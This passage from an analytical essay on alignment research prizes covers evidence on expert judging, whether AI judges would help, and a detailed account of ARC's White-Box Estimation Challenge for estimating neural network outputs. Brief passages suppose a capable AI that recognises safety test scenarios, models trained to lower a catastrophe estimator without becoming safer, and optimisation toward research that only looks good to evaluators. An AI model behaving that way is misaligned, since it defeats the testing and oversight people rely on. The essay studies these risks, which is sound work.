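None of these contests gave the same entries to two separate panels, so they can't show how much the verdicts depended on the judges. A grant competition at a leading American research university tested expert judgement more directly. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani, two of the researchers behind the TopCoder study, ran it with Eva Guinan and Christoph Riedl and described it in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned proposals.

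In Boudreau and colleagues' study, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The researchers thought this reflected limits in how experts assess new ideas, and that neither random error nor self-interest explained it well. The finding about expertise is more secure, because random assignment lets researchers compare different experts' scores for the same proposal. Some of the novel proposals may have deserved their low scores.

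These evaluators judged plans for medical research, whereas entries in most of the alignment contests were finished arguments, and at least one contest explicitly required novelty. Still, the experiment suggests that a sponsor who wants unusual ideas shouldn't rely on specialists' average scores. The sponsor could, for instance, let each judge award one prize alone, so that an entry has to win over only one judge.

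Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can't say exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they are seldom wrong about whether it is one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that asking more people doesn't help. Examples include deciding how much an experiment on today's models reveals about a much more capable one, and combining ten studies that may all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

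Bowkis and colleagues draw their main evidence from history. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A prize jury in 1880 would have been full of distinguished people who shared this mistaken belief. Science usually recovers from such errors because someone eventually runs the right experiment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, since the decisive experiment might be the release of a dangerous system.

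This is a theoretical argument about whether AI systems can safely take over alignment research. The stakes for a prize are lower. A jury that picks the wrong essay wastes some money and perhaps sends a few people in an unhelpful direction, and the next jury can do better. But the argument weakens the hope that later juries will always know more. On questions that only a much more capable system could settle, a jury in 2035 might have little more evidence than one today.

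### Would AI judges help?

AI judges would be cheap enough to read every entry many times, which would solve the shortage of expert time. They might also know of earlier work, such as Shoham's papers, that a human judge had missed. Whether they would judge better than humans depends on how they were trained. Bowkis and colleagues argue that systems trained on human approval will pick up human errors on these tasks, and may add mistakes of their own that people don't think to look for. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes because they share their training.

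The earlier model of a noisy score, with 100 entries and a judge's error as the noise, shows how much this matters. If *k* judges mark every entry and average their marks, the variance of the average error is

s + (1 − s)/k,

where s is the share of the error variance that all the judges have in common.

| Number of judges | Winner's expected quality if errors are independent | If half the error variance is shared |
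|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

When judges share half their error variance, a hundred are hardly better than four. A sponsor would gain more from a few judges with different training, human or AI, than from a thousand runs of one model.

Entrants could also practise on an AI judge. Someone who guesses which model the sponsor uses could run 500 drafts through it and enter the one it rates highest. That would turn a juried prize back into a scored one, with all the weaknesses of a public test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, warns against optimising for alignment research that merely looks good to human evaluators. An AI judge trained to imitate those evaluators would make this optimisation much faster.

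Using AI to look for counterexamples would be safer than using it to give marks. Human judges would have to trust a model's score of 7 out of 10, but they can check a counterexample themselves, such as a description of a reporter that would pass the proposed training and still lie about the diamond. The entrant can also reply to it. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting a hard judgement into parts is useful as long as people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and a counterexample often meets that condition. The model might still miss the decisive counterexample, so judges couldn't approve a proposal just because the model found none.

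Sponsors can test AI judges before relying on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest evaluating AI research assistants on problems that researchers solved after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't recall the outcome. A sponsor could likewise ask an AI judge to rank early proposals for solving such a problem, then check whether it ranks the ones that worked above the others. Old alignment contests would make a poor test, because a current model was probably trained on years of discussion about *Goodhart Taxonomy* and *Embedded Agency*. The test would not yet work for corrigibility, because nobody has an answer to check the rankings against.

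## Do solved sub-problems lead to the hard ones?

A sponsor who can't test solutions to a conceptual problem, and doesn't trust a jury to judge them, can pay for work on a smaller part of the problem that can be scored. The reply that Dai attributes to Christiano, like much of the case for measurable targets, depends on such parts leading toward a solution to the whole problem. Wentworth thinks most of them lead nowhere useful.

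The Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest on random neural networks, is a good case to examine because its sponsor, a theory group, regards the scored problem as only a first step. "White-box" means that entrants can look inside the network. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls its wider agenda an ambitious bet on the core difficulties of alignment.

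### Predicting a network without running it

The networks in the contest pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. In the warm-up round, the networks had eight layers of 256 neurons, with random weights. Entrants had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the final layer over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

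The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. One layer takes 256 × 256 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 131,000 operations, so a run through all eight layers takes about a million. The warm-up budget was 6.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per network, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). (AIcrowd is the company that runs the contest.) That buys about 65,000 runs. The mean squared error of an average over N runs is

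V / N,

where V measures how much the output varies from one input to the next. For the deeper networks of the next round, one entrant put V at about 0.04. The larger budget in that round again bought about 65,000 runs, which leaves a mean squared error of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, or a typical error of 0.0008. Each further decimal place takes 100 times as many runs.

The alternative is to calculate the average from the weights. Take a first-layer neuron with two inputs, weighted 0.6 and 0.8. Its sum follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²), which is 1. If a sum has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average after the neuron turns negative values into zeros is

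μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. Here the formula gives 0.399 after a handful of operations. An average over 65,000 random inputs would typically miss that by about 0.002.

The difficulty starts in the second layer. Its inputs no longer follow a bell curve, because the first layer has cut off their negative halves. A weighted sum of 256 such inputs is close to a bell curve but slightly lopsided, and small errors carry over from each layer to the next. The Alignment Research Center's method, cumulant propagation, also tracks this lopsidedness. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first is the average, the second covers spread and how neurons vary together, and the third measures lopsidedness. A full table of third cumulants for 256 neurons has 256³ (about 17 million) entries, so practical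 versions must compress it.

Wider layers bring each sum closer to a bell curve, while extra layers give the errors more chances to build up. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (MLPs are simple layered networks like these) reports that at any fixed depth, its best algorithm beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

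### Why start with random networks?

The average output of a random network is not useful in itself. The organisers ultimately want to estimate how often a highly capable AI system would do something catastrophic, such as undermining human control in an unusual situation. The Alignment Research Center doubts that running such a system on a huge number of inputs would give a reliable estimate, since the system may not be fooled by scenarios that testers design to provoke such behaviour.

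Sampling is likely to miss rare behaviour even when no system is hiding anything. If a failure happens on one input in 6.5 million, 65,000 runs have about a 1 percent chance of showing it. The Alignment Research Center found that cumulant propagation could sometimes estimate a probability to within 30 percent even when it was 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation.

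The researchers compare their plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network has random weights before training begins. The inductive step, which they expect to be much harder, would be a way to update the estimate each time training changes the weights slightly. Their current methods start from bell curves and track the simplest departures from them, but training can make particular, more complicated departures important. They suspect that the algorithm could work from extra "advice" about which departures to track. This idea rests on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture they set out in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. It holds, roughly, that an algorithm with a suitable explanation of a network can estimate the network's behaviour at least as well as sampling can.

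ARC's researchers also think a score has improved their own theoretical work. In *ARC progress update*, Eric (2025) described that year's conceptual and theoretical progress as the fastest since Eric's first internship there in 2022, and credited most of it to the more specific goal of beating random sampling. ARC had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but its researchers say they discovered the details that make it accurate only after they adopted that goal. This is good evidence that a measurable target can help theorists, although it is the researchers' own assessment, and they already had the central idea when they began improving the number.

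The organisers now think hill-climbing can advance some of their core problems. They describe their earlier prizes as more pedagogical or less central to the agenda. AI systems are rapidly getting better at hill-climbing, and the organisers also wanted to see what those systems could do with such a problem.

### Paying for scores and paying for ideas

After the unpaid warm-up, the contest had two phases with prizes.

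| Prize | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Second-best score | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third-best score | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $100,000 |

A fifth of the money was therefore for ideas. AIcrowd's guidelines leave that award to the Alignment Research Center's discretion. The judges want whatever most improves their understanding of how to estimate a random network's behaviour. They are less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, performance engineering, and opaque AI-optimised code. They make exceptions for sampling methods that exploit interesting structure and for AI-written code that people can decipher. The organisers said they would review roughly the ten best entries, and possibly more, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026).

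The scoring rule, however, rewards some of the things that interest the judges least. An entry's score on each network is

mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computation it used, B is the budget, and a lower score is better. Suppose a plain sampler makes N runs that cost c each. Its error is V/N and it uses Nc/B of the budget, so its score is Vc/B. N has cancelled out. Once a sampler is using more than a tenth of the budget, extra runs don't improve its score at all. Entrants can choose their inputs more cleverly, which lowers V, or they can make each run cheaper, which is mostly engineering.

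### Sampling wins Phase 1

For Phase 1, AIcrowd made the networks four times deeper, with 32 layers. One of the 311 entrants, a security engineer who publishes as jamesrahenry, catalogued the methods that others had made public. The main sources are *A technique census of Phase 1* (August 2026) and a longer update with the same title (jamesrahenry, 2026). The table gives some of the public scores.

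| Phase 1 entry or method | Score in units of 10⁻⁷ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Keenan Pepper, no sampling | 19.5 |
| Team Puffi, no sampling | 16.5 |
| Plain random sampling | About 6.5 |
| Team Puffi, sampling with corrections | 0.9 |
| Top of the final public leaderboard, method unpublished | 0.18 |

Most of the strong published entries sampled inputs, but not at random. In these networks, doubling an input doubles the output, so an entrant can calculate the effect of an input's size exactly and only needs to sample its direction. Four teams separately built the same set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly around a sphere. One team proved that the set comes within 0.023 percent of the best possible result for fixed sets of that size with no negative weights. Others saved computation by skipping neurons that almost never fire.

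The best entries often used formulas to correct the samples. Team Puffi calculated what the averages should be after nine layers and compared them with the averages from its samples. Samples that are too high at that point tend to be too high at the end, so the team subtracted part of the discrepancy from its final answer. This cut the squared error by about 18 percent.

Entrants who avoided sampling altogether did much worse. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, trained a neural network to carry the estimate from layer to layer. After submitting, Pepper found that the learned mechanism at the centre of the design used 61 percent of the computation and had almost no effect on the predictions.

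*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* explains that the team filed one entry for its ideas and another for its score. The ideas entry used algebra from cosmology to compress the fourth cumulants. On 30 new networks, it had 77 percent less squared error than the Alignment Research Center's third-cumulant method, the sponsor's preferred approach. But its score was 18 times worse than that of the team's other entry, which used sampling, and worse than plain sampling, so judges who read only the ten best-scoring entries would never see it.

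A tuned constant can also raise an interesting theoretical question, which a sponsor would miss by dismissing it as mere tuning. One entrant found that multiplying the answer from a standard formula by 0.9921 cut its squared error to about a third. Another team later arrived at 0.9928. The formula therefore overestimates by a little under 1 percent in both cases, but nobody has explained why.

### "Score prizes reward silence"

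According to the first census, "score prizes reward silence" while contribution prizes reward publishing. It cited an entrant who had scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own, nearly all undocumented. There were fewer silent competitors than that count suggests, because a team could submit up to 50 times a day. Entrants could also send their write-ups to the organisers privately. Still, only about 20 participants, including some of the top-ranked ones, had published their findings by the time jamesrahenry wrote a plain-language account in August.

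Anyone who planned to enter Phase 2 had reason to keep quiet about their methods. This hid the methods from rivals more than from the sponsor, because the organisers had everyone's code and could require prizewinners to release theirs under an open-source licence. But working out an idea from code can be slow, especially if an AI system wrote the code and the entrant doesn't fully understand it.

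For a time, two scores at the top of the leaderboard were far better than any published method could explain. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out that one submission used the same amount of computation on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, which was very unlikely to be chance. AIcrowd replied that prizes would be decided using new networks. The two extreme scores disappeared when the organisers recalculated the leaderboard. Another entrant had found that one operation was counted as about half the computation it actually used, and reported both the bug and the invalid score it had produced.

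The new leader had still not published their method in August. Its squared error was about a fifth of that of the evenly spread directions, so the method may be the most interesting idea in Phase 1, though only the leader and perhaps the organisers have seen it.

### A new shape for Phase 2

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) notes that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers responded by making the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that cumulant methods could compete. They also banned ways of doing arithmetic that their software couldn't count.

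An experiment by Jamesrahenry, an entrant, shows how much a network's shape matters. It compared a basic formula method with plain sampling, using equal compute, on networks of different widths and depths. Sampling overtook the formulas by about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, but not until at least 48 layers in networks 1,024 neurons wide. The Phase 1 networks had a shape close to the point where the two methods tie.

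The change worked. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo estimated that plain sampling would score about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on the new networks. 504aldo's entry, which used no sampling, scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times better. Large language models are also much wider than they are deep, which is a reasonable argument for the new shape. But the organisers chose that shape because they expected their preferred approach to do well on it, so the Phase 2 scores aren't independent evidence that reading the weights generally beats sampling.

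504aldo, a one-person team ranked around tenth in September, published the code, a history of each version, and 25 failed ideas. The history is an unusually clear record of hill-climbing.

| Stage | Squared error | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers' example, using means and covariances | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |
| Compressed third cumulants added | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
| Fourth cumulants approximated from covariances | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% |
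| A further correction to the third cumulants | 2.08 × 10⁻⁸ | 51% |
| Seven more versions | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |

Nearly all the accuracy came from the first two changes. One fit the Alignment Research Center's published method within the budget, since the full version would have needed 3.7 times as much. The other used a new finding, that much of the information in the fourth cumulants follows from the covariances and a single number for each layer, though 504aldo doesn't know why. The last seven versions halved the score without making the estimate any more accurate. Part of that reduction came from another discovery about the networks, that the effects of earlier layers gradually concentrate in fewer directions, and part from faster matrix multiplication.

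504aldo's decision to publish the code had mixed effects. One participant counted 13 exact copies under other people's accounts. Another changed a single setting and improved the score by 3.5 percent. A third tried to reproduce the finding about fourth cumulants and got a very different result, because they had measured a different quantity from 504aldo. The exchange exposed a mistake in 504aldo's description, which 504aldo then corrected. This is how a research field ought to work, but it began only because 504aldo had given up on catching the leaders. 504aldo could not work out how they got slightly better accuracy with about 60 percent of the compute.

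Entrants could also improve a score without learning much about networks. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that took 75 percent of its answer from the organisers' example and 25 percent from a sampling method that someone else had written. The sampler's squared error was 2.65 times as large as the example's. If the two sets of errors had nothing in common, the error of the blend, relative to the example alone, would be

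0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 2.65 = 0.73.

The measured figure was 0.75, because the errors were slightly correlated. So a weighted average of two known methods cut the error by a quarter. AI systems did nearly all the research and writing for this entry, and Claude wrote every line of the estimator under 504aldo's direction.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and a participant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. As of early December 2026, final results don't appear to be public for either phase, and AIcrowd doesn't appear to have published its promised report classifying the methods. The known scores therefore come from the public leaderboard or entrants' own tests, and the rankings could differ on new networks.

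### Would the work outlast the contest?

Wentworth's standard is that research should stay useful whatever solves the rest of the problem. Estimating rare failures fits this standard well, because however people eventually train safe AI systems, they will want to know how often those systems fail.

Most of the Phase 1 methods do badly. The 66,048 directions help because the random inputs are equally likely to point in any direction and because doubling an input doubles the output. Text that people send to a language model has no such symmetry. Better sampling also does little to find rare failures. The most accurate published Phase 1 entry had about a quarter of plain sampling's squared error, which plain sampling could match with four times as many runs. That many runs would raise the chance of seeing a one-in-6.5-million failure from 1 percent to 4 percent.

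Cumulant methods have better prospects, but the contest tests them only on averages, which barely depend on rare events. Suppose one output is 1 when a failure occurs and 0 otherwise, and the failure occurs on one input in 6.5 million. An estimator that ignores the failure is off by 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, a squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The leading Phase 2 entries had squared errors of nearly 2 × 10⁻⁸, about 800,000 times larger. An entrant could therefore win while discarding information about rare failures that the organisers will eventually need. The Alignment Research Center's own tests of rare events were encouraging, but a version compressed to win on averages may not keep that advantage. A later round could score estimates of small probabilities directly.

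The Alignment Research Center's plan also requires something for the estimator to estimate, a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are. Developers would then train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably low. Defining that function is a conceptual problem, like defining corrigibility, and better estimates for random networks won't solve it. The estimator would also have to be hard to manipulate, because this training would favour models that lowered the estimate even if they were no safer.

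The bet can be a good one even if it will probably fail. Suppose the methods have a one-in-five chance of extending to trained networks, and the rest of the plan then has an even chance of working. Solving the base case would lead to safe systems by this route one time in ten, which could easily justify $150,000 in prizes. Failure would also be informative, because the larger plan can't do without this sub-problem. If nobody could beat sampling even on random networks, the organisation could drop the plan before it spent years on trained ones. A sponsor who picks a problem merely because it resembles the hard one learns much less when entrants fail, and may not learn much when they succeed.

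The prize money pays only for work on the base case, and the harder inductive step has no contest. This division may be sensible. The Alignment Research Center's salaried researchers are working on trained networks while outsiders compete on the base case, which can be scored, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom advised employers to separate easily measured tasks from the rest. A contest on trained networks would also be harder to design fairly, because entrants could use unlimited computation beforehand to fit a predictor to whatever kind of network the organisers chose. The danger is that steady progress on the base case becomes a reason to keep refining it.

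Once the winners have released their code, the organisers or anyone else could fairly easily test whether the estimators' advantage over sampling lasts as networks are trained. They could run the estimators on networks trained for 10, 100 or 1,000 steps and compare them with sampling using the same amount of compute. Some estimators contain constants fitted to random networks, so a fair comparison would let entrants refit them. If the advantage fades slowly, researchers have a basis for the inductive step. If it is gone after ten steps, another prize for random networks would be hard to justify as a step toward safer AI.
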